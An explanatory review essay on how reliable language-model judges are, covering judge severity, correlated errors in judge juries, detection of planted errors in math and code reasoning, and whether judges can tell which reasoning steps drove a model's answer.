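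The two groups partly differed in their average marks, which are less noisy than individual marks. The students gave their lowest marks to the last step, which asks whether the restriction was necessary in a democratic society. But for two of the three prompts given to GPT-5.4, the judges gave theirs to the step before it, which asks whether the restriction had a legitimate aim. Both groups ranked the three prompts in the same order. The judges' agreement with each other was also specific to one criterion. On conciseness, their alpha was 0.08, no better than the students' 0.11.

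### Severity

Two judges can rank the same work alike and still give very different marks. *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preregistered audit, had twelve judges mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1000 (Sunkavalli, 2026). Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient, averaging 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe, averaging 189 points below them. Yet their correlations with the human marks were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, and the correlations for all twelve judges were between 0.47 and 0.56.

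A correlation can't detect severity, because it compares each mark with the same judge's average:

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x* − x̄)² Σ(*y* − ȳ)²)

If a judge takes 200 points off every essay, its average ȳ falls by 200 and each mark's difference from the average, *y* − ȳ, stays the same. A rank correlation doesn't change either, since the order is the same. Suppose people give four essays 500, 600, 700 and 800 points. A judge that adds 30 to each mark and one that subtracts 189 both have a correlation of 1 with the human marks. But if the pass mark is 600, the first judge passes three essays and the second passes one.

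In the audit, 56% of all essays were ones that people had passed but Amazon's Nova Lite failed, using a pass mark of 600. After Sunkavalli used 100 human-marked essays to estimate and remove the average offset, that figure fell to 10%, but Nova Lite now passed another 16% of essays that people had failed. The human marks came from online correction services, so it is uncertain how severe the judges were in absolute terms, but this doesn't affect the 219-point gap between the judges. On a set of English essays, two trained human raters differed in severity by about 1% of the scale, while the judges spread over 15% to 33% of it.

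Severity matters less if the same judge grades everything and only the ranking counts, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the order. It matters when a developer keeps only the traces that score at least 4, or when different judges grade different models. The audit also tested whether correcting for severity would change which judges looked most accurate, and found no change larger than chance could produce.

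Judges may also compress the scale, marking weak work too high and strong work too low. On the Brazilian essays, they averaged 62 points above the human mark for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Part of this is a statistical artefact, because essays with very high human marks include some that the human overrated, and a second grader would tend to mark those lower. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human's marks and compared the judges' marks with another human's. The compression remained on two of the four essay sets, was absent on one, and was reversed on the last.

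### Different scales or different ideas of quality?

A severe judge can be corrected if it otherwise values the same things as people. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, try to separate the two cases with a model from educational testing. Every item has a hidden quality θ, and the probability that a judge gives it a mark of at least *k* is

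*P*(mark ≥ *k*) = 1/(1 + exp(−α(θ − β*ₖ*)))

α is how sharply the marks respond to quality, and β*ₖ* is the quality at which a mark of *k* or more becomes more likely than not. A severe judge's thresholds are all high. A judge that compresses the scale has a very low threshold for giving more than the bottom mark and a very high one for giving the top mark.

When seven judges marked the coherence of summaries, the quality estimated from each judge's marks rose with the human mark, though at different rates. The judges seemed to measure roughly what people measured, but on a different scale. In one test of image quality, the estimates sometimes fell as the human mark rose. On the image tasks generally, the judges' marks were highly reliable under the statistical model (0.80 to 0.96) but barely correlated with human marks, so rescaling them would not help.

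*Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026) argues that each judge has its own stable notion of quality. Nine judges scored 120 items three times each, and their agreement was close to zero (alpha 0.042). Yet a program could identify the judge from the scores alone 77% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Differences in severity could explain much of this, since alpha counts a constant offset as disagreement and a program can recognise a harsh judge by its low marks. The essay audit gives clearer evidence because it separates the sources of variation. Severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in marks, and random differences between repeated runs for 7.8%. Another 14.3% came from particular judges consistently overrating or underrating particular essays, which correcting for severity would not remove.

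### When a new version replaces the judge

Changing the judge can change the grades even if the work stays the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average mark shifted in all five. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133 points, while moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. In the Claude case, the correlation with human marks barely changed (0.51 and 0.53), so a developer who checked only the correlation would have missed the shift and might have concluded that the writers had got worse. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

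A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), no MiniMax release showed a statistically significant improvement over the previous one on any of three pairwise test sets. Among Qwen3 models of different sizes, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests, and only on two of the sets.

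### Judges make the same mistakes

A jury of judges is supposed to cancel out individual errors. If each judge is right more often than not and the errors are independent, the majority becomes more accurate as the jury grows (Condorcet's jury theorem). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judges from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

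Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The actual jury reached 72.0%, barely above the best single judge's 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, although fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost certainly be right.

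The usual summary is the effective number of votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *c*, then

effective votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

For Kohli's judges, *c* was 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 9/4.13 ≈ 2.2 independent votes. With more similar judges, that figure would approach but never exceed 1/*c* ≈ 2.6.

Better judges make fewer errors, but they may make more of those errors on the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies on RewardBench, a set of preferred and rejected replies. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

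Some of the measured correlation may come from errors in the answer key. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently errs on 4% of pairs. The judges will usually all be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs, so the measured correlation will be about 0.46 even though their real errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors made little difference, but they tested ten open-weight judges that were wrong far more often, so a few bad labels mattered less.

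*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three LLM judges on the items where Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text, had made its most confident errors. The LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. On all seven test sets with graded scales, Jev and the LLM judges also agreed with each other more than with the human labels. However, where several people had rated the items, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on. The raters had also followed each benchmark's own instructions, which the judges didn't see, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of a different rubric.

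Shared mistakes can also distort comparisons between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it sometimes rejected their correct answers.

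### Why juries gain so little

Asking one judge repeatedly adds the least information. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the errors of repeated Qwen3 votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 on one test set. At 0.95, five votes are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.95) ≈ 1.04 independent votes. Even very high agreement between a model's own answers can mislead. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, by now an old model, answered hard science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

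Using different models helps more, but not as much as the number of judges suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch found no jury that was significantly more accurate than its best member. Kohli tried weighting votes by accuracy and other standard corrections, but these closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct labels. More independence also doesn't guarantee more accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five weaker open-weight ones, the jury had 3.8 effective votes and was right 91.5% of the time. The three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had only 1.4 effective votes but were right 93.3% of the time.

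Counting every vote as separate evidence can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of replies produce 1,000 votes, but the votes still cover only 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether the judges significantly favoured one side. In one category, 28% of the sets gave a significant result only when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, compared with at most 2% in mathematics.

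A jury can still help a developer who doesn't know which judge to trust. Kohli's jury was about 4.5 points more accurate than its average member, and identifying the best member required the correct labels.

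## Can judges find errors that are known to be there?

When a judge disagrees with human marks, either could be wrong. Researchers avoid much of this doubt by deliberately introducing errors into sound reasoning, so they know what and where the errors are. In these tests, judges usually notice that something is wrong, but they are worse at identifying the faulty step, and they flag a lot of sound reasoning as faulty.

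### One false step in a sound solution

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems in which people had labelled every step. They kept 450 solutions, with a median of 13 steps, in which every step was labelled "correct and useful". In each, they picked a random step between 30% and 90% of the way through and had a language model rewrite it so that it sounded natural but no longer followed from the steps before it. The rewrite could flip an inequality, swap two quantities or apply the wrong rule. One changed "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is true but doesn't fit the solution. They left all the other steps unchanged.

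Mittal and Arike call the property they test "faithfulness", but they mean validity and completeness.

The three judges, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, all date from 2025. In the first experiment, a judge saw the solution up to the altered step and had to decide whether that step followed, then did the same with the original step. In the second, it saw the whole solution and had to name the first step that didn't follow, if there was one. It also did this for the unaltered solution.

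| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single step** | | | |
| Rejects the altered step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Rejects the original step (false alarm) | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| **Full solution** | | | |
| Flags the altered solution | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Names the altered step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Flags the flawless solution (false alarm) | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

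DeepSeek caught the most altered steps, but it also rejected 30% of the originals. At these rates, if it checked a 13-step solution with one false step, one step at a time, it would have a 95% chance of catching the false step and would wrongly reject an average of 3.6 of the 12 correct ones (12 × 0.296). o4-mini would have a 92% chance of catching the false step and would wrongly reject an average of 1.2 correct ones.

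Some judges caught errors that others missed. All three caught the same 79.8% of the altered steps, and Mittal and Arike suggest that combining the judges could raise detection above 98%. But a rule that rejects a step whenever any judge objects would also reject at least 29.6% of the sound steps, because DeepSeek alone rejects that many.

The altered steps that o4-mini caught were about 1.7 times as dense in mathematical symbols as those it missed. It can check an equation against the earlier steps, but it may accept a false step in words because the step sounds right. When it accepted a false step, its explanation often just affirmed the step, for instance by calling it "a valid next step". This suggests that it went by plausibility, but it missed only about 36 steps, a small sample to generalise from.

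### Noticing an error and finding it

When the judges could see the full solution, they flagged 88% to 94% of the altered solutions but named the right step in only 56% to 68%. Guessing would find the right step about once in 13 tries, so the judges did far better than chance. When they flagged an altered solution, they were within two steps of the error 76% to 81% of the time, so a person could use their answers to decide where to start reading.

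The judges rank differently on the two tasks. DeepSeek caught the most altered steps and GPT-4.1 the fewest, but o4-mini was best at naming the altered step in a full solution and DeepSeek was worst. Much of this reversal arises because DeepSeek flags errors more readily, and the first ranking doesn't penalise false alarms. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate puts o4-mini first in both experiments, with 82 points for single steps and 54 for full solutions. GPT-4.1 still scores higher than DeepSeek on single steps (71 to 65) but lower on full solutions (34 to 39). GPT-4.1 beat DeepSeek at naming the altered step by only 1.8 points, or 8 solutions out of 450, which is too few to say which is better.

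False alarms probably explain part of the gap between noticing an error and finding it. The judges had to name the first step that didn't follow, so if a judge objected to a sound step before the planted error, its answer counted as wrong even if it had also spotted the planted error. On average, all three judges named a step that was too early, by 0.4 to 1.2 steps, which fits this explanation.

Some of the false alarms may have occurred because the judges in both experiments saw the solution but not the problem. If a problem gives the sides of a triangle as 3 and 4 and a step uses those numbers, a judge that hasn't seen the problem can't tell where they came from. The single-step instructions also said that the earlier steps had to contain all the information needed, so a judge that applied this rule strictly would have had to reject some sound steps. Mittal and Arike used only one prompt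 per task, and they note that better prompts might remove some of the failures.

When models make their own errors, judges may instead name a step that comes too late, because later steps build on the mistake. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) explains that a judge checking a trace piece by piece may accept the step that introduced the error and reject a later one where its consequences show. The planted errors in *C²-Faith* have no such consequences, because the later steps come from the original solution.

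The gap also appeared in older tests. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes one, BIG-Bench Mistake, in which models had to find the first wrong step in five kinds of task, including word sorting and multistep arithmetic. According to Mittal and Arike, models struggled to find the errors but could correct them once they knew where the errors were.

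Models can also recognise an error in isolation that they overlook in a longer argument. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a simple formal language so that a program could check every inference. The models often made logical errors that they rejected when shown the same inference on its own.

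### Objecting to the corrected version too

In medicine, some models had the opposite problem. They found the right sentence but couldn't tell whether it was wrong. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on pairs of clinical notes in three languages. The notes in each pair differed in one sentence, which contained a medical error in one note and was correct in the other. The model saw one note at a time, decided whether it contained an error and cited its evidence. In most of the pairs where a model flagged both notes as containing an error, it had cited the faulty sentence in the faulty note.

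Zhang and Beheshti count a pair as solved only if the model judges both notes correctly. Flipping a coin for each note would solve 25% of pairs, and 13 of the 15 models did worse than that. This doesn't mean they were worse than a coin on single notes. The share of pairs with two correct verdicts and the share with two wrong ones are related by

both right − both wrong = (share of faulty notes flagged) + (share of sound notes passed) − 1

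A model that flags 70% of faulty notes and passes 50% of sound ones has a balanced accuracy of 60%, which is better than chance. But if it never gets both notes of a pair wrong, it judges both correctly in only 20% of pairs. This is because the two notes are almost identical, and the model gives both the same verdict in most pairs.

The usual measures, such as F1, can hide this. F1 combines the share of flagged notes that are faulty with the share of faulty notes that the model flags. With equal numbers of faulty and sound notes, a model that flags every note has an F1 of 0.67 but solves no pairs.

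In *C²-Faith*, GPT-4.1 flagged 54.9% of the flawless solutions, so it judged both versions correctly for at most 45.1% of the 450 problems. By the equation above, it did so for at least 34.4%.

Judges are much better at locating an error when they only have to compare two texts. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges checked answers against source passages, some of which the researchers had altered. When the judges flagged an error, they cited an altered passage 94.0% to 98.5% of the time. These figures exclude the errors they missed, but they show that locating an error need not be the hard part. A judge can find a contradiction between an answer and its source by reading both, but it has to work out what should have followed to find a false inference.

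### When steps are missing

In their third experiment, Mittal and Arike deleted steps instead of altering them. They removed 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle region of each solution, rounding up, which comes to 1, 3, 4 or 6 steps in a typical 13-step solution. This time they showed the judges the problem being solved and asked them to rate the completeness of the reasoning from 0 to 4, where 4 means all the reasoning is present, 3 means most of it is, and 2 means several important steps are missing.

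The table gives the average scores, with the Spearman correlation between each judge's scores and the reference scores in brackets.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 (+0.134) | 3.90 (−0.006) | 3.75 (+0.151) |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 (+0.126) | 3.86 (+0.048) | 3.63 (+0.200) |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 (+0.211) | 3.67 (+0.089) | 3.26 (+0.237) |
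| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 (+0.331) | 3.29 (+0.149) | 2.91 (+0.331) |

The judges' average scores stayed near 3 even when 70% of the middle steps were deleted. From the lightest to the heaviest deletion, their scores fell by 0.61 to 0.87 points, while the reference score fell by 1.30.

Eleven of the twelve correlations are positive, and the only negative one, −0.006, is effectively zero. DeepSeek's values at 30% and 50% are not statistically distinguishable from zero either. So the judges ranked the solutions poorly, but not backwards. The coarse scale is partly responsible. At the lightest deletion, DeepSeek gave 95% of the solutions the top mark, which left few differences to rank. Each correlation also compares only solutions with the same share of steps missing, so it doesn't measure whether the judges scored heavily cut solutions lower than lightly cut ones.

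The reference scores are less certain than the planted errors because they come from GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges. To produce them, it was given the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. Mittal and Arike see no strong sign that this dual role favoured GPT-4.1, since o4-mini's averages were closer to the reference at every level. But a grader given a list of the deleted steps may mark down a solution that is still easy to follow, for instance when the next step makes the deleted one obvious. Without human scores, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from judges scoring too high and how much from reference scores that are too low.

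### Errors in reasoning about code

Errors that models make on their own may be harder to spot than planted ones. CodeRQ-Bench, introduced in *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), contains 732 reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o from four datasets. Two of the datasets cover writing code, one covers summarising it and one covers finding bugs. Experts labelled the reasoning in each trace as correct or incorrect. On the two datasets that Li and colleagues built, the three annotators agreed almost perfectly before discussing their differences (kappa 0.91 and 0.95).

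Li and colleagues first examined three published methods for grading reasoning. ReCEval splits each step into premises and a conclusion, and a small language model checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. SocREval has GPT-4 write its own answer before it grades the trace. CaSE has GPT-4 score each step using only the problem and the steps before it. Li and colleagues used the midpoint of each scale as the pass mark and found 1,069 scores that contradicted the experts. Of these, 709 were missed errors and 360 were false alarms.

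If each of the three methods scored every trace, they produced 2,196 scores, and nearly half were wrong. Together, they would have passed 63% of the flawed traces and 66% of the sound ones, so a pass gave almost no information about whether the reasoning was correct.

The AUROC values, which don't depend on a pass mark, are also poor. For six existing methods on four datasets, they range from 0.455 to 0.677, where 0.5 is chance. A plain LLM judge scored between 0.496 and 0.543. Five of the 24 values are significantly above chance. Seven are below 0.5, but none significantly, and the lowest is equivalent to a rank correlation of −0.09. These results are evidence that the judges are weak, but they don't show that judges rank traces backwards.

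These methods use GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old. But the model wasn't the only limit, since VERA, an evaluator that Li and colleagues built on GPT-4o-mini with web search, scored 0.64 to 0.72.

One of the four datasets, CoderEval-RE, may not test the grading of reasoning separately from the grading of answers. Every method has exactly the same results there whether Li and colleagues compare the method's scores with the correctness of the reasoning or of the code, which suggests that the two sets of labels are identical.

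### Why the graders of code reasoning went wrong

Li and colleagues traced the 1,069 wrong scores to five causes, and a score could have more than one. The table divides the cases with each cause into missed errors and false alarms.

| Cause | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Not checking claims against documentation or other evidence | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Overlooking that the task is ambiguous | 77.4% | 22.6% |
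| Comparing the trace with an answer the judge wrote itself | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| Combining the scores for individual steps badly | 24.7% | 75.3% |
| Misreading statements about code | 9.0% | 91.0% |

The first three causes mostly lead judges to accept plausible but flawed reasoning. In one case, a model had to write a function that resets a program's logging system, and its plan included a call to `logging.shutdown()`. According to the Python documentation, this command is for when a program exits, and the program shouldn't use the logging system afterwards. The plan reads well, and CaSE gave it full marks.

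Another task was to set some options for the programming language R, but the description didn't say which. The model chose some without mentioning that it was guessing, and CaSE again gave full marks. A third task asked for a list of "silenced" arguments. The model assumed that these were the arguments with the value False, though the task didn't say so. SocREval made the same assumption in its own answer and gave the trace 5 out of 5. Shared mistakes like this one also make juries of models less useful.

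The last two causes mostly led to false alarms, and they stem more from how the methods work than from what a language model can judge. CaSE gave a sound trace 1 out of 3, although 16 of its 18 steps had full marks, because the other two "steps" were section headings that had scored zero. ReCEval's small model, trained on ordinary language, treated instructions such as "split", "convert" and "return" as possible contradictions.

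The taxonomy relies on a language model, GPT-5.2, which diagnosed each wrong score and sorted the diagnoses into categories. The researchers checked 65 cases and accepted 61. GPT-5.2 had the correct label when it explained why the method had failed, so the diagnoses are reasonable explanations after the fact. Li and colleagues didn't test each one by removing the supposed cause and grading the trace again.

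### Judges from 2026

Newer judges do fairly well on mathematical proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on proofs of olympiad-level problems, written by other models and graded by human experts. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%, mainly because the model rejected more correct proofs.

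Naik and colleagues also looked at how a smaller model, GPT-OSS-120B, missed errors. It sometimes repeated the flawed argument and approved it, and sometimes filled a gap in the proof with its own argument without reporting the gap.

A judge can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. To check for this, the researchers gave GPT-5 Mini a correct proof and a marking scheme and had it describe the actual error in each of 140 flawed proofs. Two small judges then read the flawed proofs with prompts designed for finding errors. About 85% of the errors they reported matched GPT-5 Mini's descriptions.

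Judges from the same generation did much worse on the work of research agents, systems that search for sources over many steps and write a report. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted 472 failures in such work, and two annotators checked each one. In some of these failures the agent repeated an earlier search instead of filling a gap, and in others it invented a finding or cited the wrong source. Fourteen judges scored the original and the altered version separately, and a judge succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. The table shows the success rates of five of them.

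| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

No judge reached 55% in any column, but chance isn't 50% here because a tie counts as a failure. A judge that always gave both versions the same score would get 0%. The reasoning score was the average of four marks from 1 to 5, and a judge that picked these marks at random would succeed about 45% of the time, almost exactly the best result in that column. A judge with noisy marks can therefore have a higher success rate than a steady one that misses the same errors. Ties and cases where the judge preferred the altered version both count as failures, so a low success rate doesn't mean that the judge ranked the versions backwards.

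A judge may also detect an error without lowering its marks. In one example, the only change to a long report replaced "admits" with "admit", which hardly justifies a lower mark on a coarse scale.

Results improved when the judges assessed individual steps, with the earlier steps as context. For failures in reasoning, GPT-5.4's score rose from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. The judges were shown the altered step, so they no longer had to find it in a long trace. However, judges that read the whole trace were better at spotting failures that depend on context, such as a summary of earlier results that doesn't identify what is still missing.

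More recent models may be better at finding the faulty step. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra marked the errors in traces that had led to wrong answers. GPT-6.1 Sol confirmed 42 of a sample of 48 as real errors (87.5%), but accepted GPT-6 Astra's corrections for only 33 of those 42. These figures aren't comparable with the 56% to 68% in *C²-Faith*, where a judge had to name one particular step. They also leave out any errors that GPT-6 Astra missed, and GPT-6.1 Sol may share some of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes because both models come from OpenAI.

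## Can a judge tell from the text which steps produced the answer?

It is harder for a judge to tell which steps led a model to its answer than to find a planted error, which is there in the text. Whether a step affected the answer depends on what the model would have answered if it had written something else. The trace records only one of the many ways the model could have continued, so the judge has to guess at the others. The model may also have done some of its reasoning without writing it down.

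In an example from *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), a model working on a geometry problem wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and, later, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". Both read like routine self-checks. The first did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

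### Measuring what a step contributes

Du and colleagues measure a step's importance with a quantity from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. They stop a trace just before the step, let the same model continue from there many times, and record how often it earns the reward. Then they do the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

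*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* is the question with all the steps so far, and *a* is the next step. *V* is the expected reward when the model continues from *s*, and *Q* is the expected reward when it continues from *s* with *a* added. The reward is either 1 or 0, so *V* and *Q* are probabilities. In the main results, the reward is 1 if the continuation ends in the same answer as the original trace, whether or not that answer is correct. In a second version, the reward is 1 if the continuation ends in the correct answer.

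Suppose a trace ends in the answer 12. From just before a step, 26 of 50 continuations also end in 12, and from just after it, 47 of 50 do. The step's estimated advantage is 47/50 − 26/50 = 0.42. If 46 of 50 continuations end in 12 after the next step, that step's estimated advantage is −0.02, which is probably noise.

Fifty continuations are enough to detect a large jump but not a small one. If a step raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.60, the standard error of the estimated increase is about 0.10, as large as the increase. Detecting such a step reliably on its own would take about 392 continuations at each point. Du and colleagues instead divide each trace into stretches where the probability is roughly constant and pool the counts within each stretch. A stretch of 25 steps then supplies 1,250 continuations.

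They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% certain that the probability jumps by more than 0.1 there. When they split the continuations in half, 97% to 99% of the steps they picked using one half held up in the other. The method can wrongly credit one step with a change that built up over several, but they estimate that at most 13% of traces contain such a gradual change.

The data are solutions by small Qwen3 models to 180 mathematics problems, from grade-school to competition level. Consequential steps are rare, making up 1.8% of all steps in the main test set, which the 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote without its extended "thinking" mode.

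### How well judges find the important steps

Du and colleagues used four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters as judges. They gave each judge the question, a target answer, the full response and one step, and had it estimate the step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1. In the prompt, they explained what advantage means, warned that most steps are routine, and told the judge to consider how likely the answer was before and after the step. They then ranked the steps by the size of the estimate.

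Du and colleagues scored the rankings by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that the judge flags. The curve shows how precision changes as the judge flags more steps. A random ranking scores about 0.02, the share of all steps that are consequential, which is called the prevalence baseline. Even a perfect judge would score below 1, because the labels come from a limited number of continuations and contain some noise. They estimated the highest achievable score, called the noise ceiling, at about 0.6 by using half of the continuations to predict the labels computed from the other half.

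The smallest judge scored 0.021, no better than chance. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about three times the chance level but a ninth of the ceiling. In another version, the judges estimated the probability of the final answer at each point, and the researchers subtracted neighbouring estimates. The results were no better than chance at any model size.

The judges did better on responses with wrong final answers, where up to 19% of the steps they ranked highest were consequential. For responses with correct answers, the figure was at most 10% on the main datasets and 15% on a separate competition set.

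Du and colleagues then trained the same four models on the measured probabilities, using 80% of the data from five datasets. The table shows how these fine-tuned critics did on the rest.

| Fine-tuned critics | Wrong final answer | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling for the area | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the top 0.5% | 55–60% | 8–16% |
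| Noise ceiling for the top 0.5% | 61–62% | 72% |

When the answer was wrong, the critics' most confident picks were nearly as accurate as possible given the noise. When the answer was correct, most of their picks were steps that had made little difference. The pattern was similar for solutions by the larger Qwen3-8B.

Critics may do better on wrong responses because models often produce a wrong answer abruptly at the end, so a critic can do well by picking the step where it appears. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to recognise than the idea that solved a problem. But the difference depends on the reward. When the researchers measured each step's effect on the chance of a correct answer, the critics' scores fell, but relative to chance they did at least as well on correct responses as on wrong ones.

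Du and colleagues did not test a frontier model as a judge, and a stronger judge might do better, since the prompted judges improved with size. The fine-tuned critics hardly improved with size on the main measure, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that the text contains little of the information needed. But the critics also had few examples to learn from, because the 1.7-billion-parameter model's solutions contained only 2,425 consequential steps in total.

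### Necessary steps with little advantage

A step can be essential and still have an advantage near zero, if the model would almost always have written it anyway. Suppose a model writes a certain calculation 90% of the time and then reaches its final answer 95% of the time. In the other 10% of cases it writes something else and reaches that answer only 5% of the time. Before the step, the probability of the answer is

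*V* = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

The advantage of the calculation is 0.95 − 0.86 = 0.09, just too small to count as consequential. Compared with the alternative, though, the calculation raises the probability by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Du and colleagues prove that if the model writes a step with probability π and the step's advantage is *A*, its difference from the alternatives is *A*/(1 − π), here 0.09/0.1 = 0.90. They didn't measure this difference, because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps are the same step.

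So a judge that marks such a calculation as important is wrong by this standard but right in the everyday sense. The poor scores show only that judges can't tell where a model's chances changed, not that they can't tell what an argument depends on.

Du and colleagues also found that, with thinking mode on, the model was likely to reach the correct answer from every point, including the start, in 61% of responses, up from 24%. They conclude that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But here too, each continuation includes the rest of the model's reasoning, so a high probability at the start may only mean that the model reliably reasons its way to the answer.

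### When the ground truth comes from readers

Sampling 50 continuations at every step takes a lot of compute, and many studies rely on human labels instead. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled 1,183 traces by Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as faithful or unfaithful. They had no access to the models' internal computation, so they looked for signs in the text. Some signs, such as discussing only the chosen option, suggested that the model had settled on an answer first and then justified it. Others were breaks in the argument, such as skipped steps or unexplained reversals. The experts' labels agreed closely (kappa 0.81 to 0.97), but only after they had discussed their disagreements and dropped the cases they couldn't resolve.

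One trace shows how uncertain such labels can be. A model had to say what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from Greek for "deep sleep", concluded that it had never been an abbreviation, and chose the correct option. The experts labelled the trace unfaithful because it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. But the conclusion seems to follow well enough from the etymology, and in any case the text can't show whether the model used the etymology to choose its answer.

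The experts labelled 23% of the traces with correct answers and 52% of those with wrong answers as unfaithful. Shen and colleagues then tested how well eleven methods could reproduce the labels:

- Two baselines: random guessing, and a measure of how fluent the text is.
- Five counterfactual methods, which change something and check whether the answer changes. They add mistakes to the trace, remove steps, paraphrase it, stop it early, or shuffle the answer options. If changing the trace doesn't change the answer, the method treats the trace as unfaithful.
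- Two logit-based methods, which use the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. One follows the probability of the answer as the trace unfolds, and the other measures how much the question reduces uncertainty about the trace.
- Two LLM judges. One checks each step for errors, and the other reads the whole trace and decides whether it is faithful.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the four models. The counterfactual column shows the best score among the five methods for each dataset.

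| Dataset | Random | Best counterfactual | Step judge | Whole-trace judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 31 | 42 | 53 | 67 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 35 | 46 | 55 | 62 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 25 | 52 | 57 | 59 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 37 | 49 | 54 | 60 |

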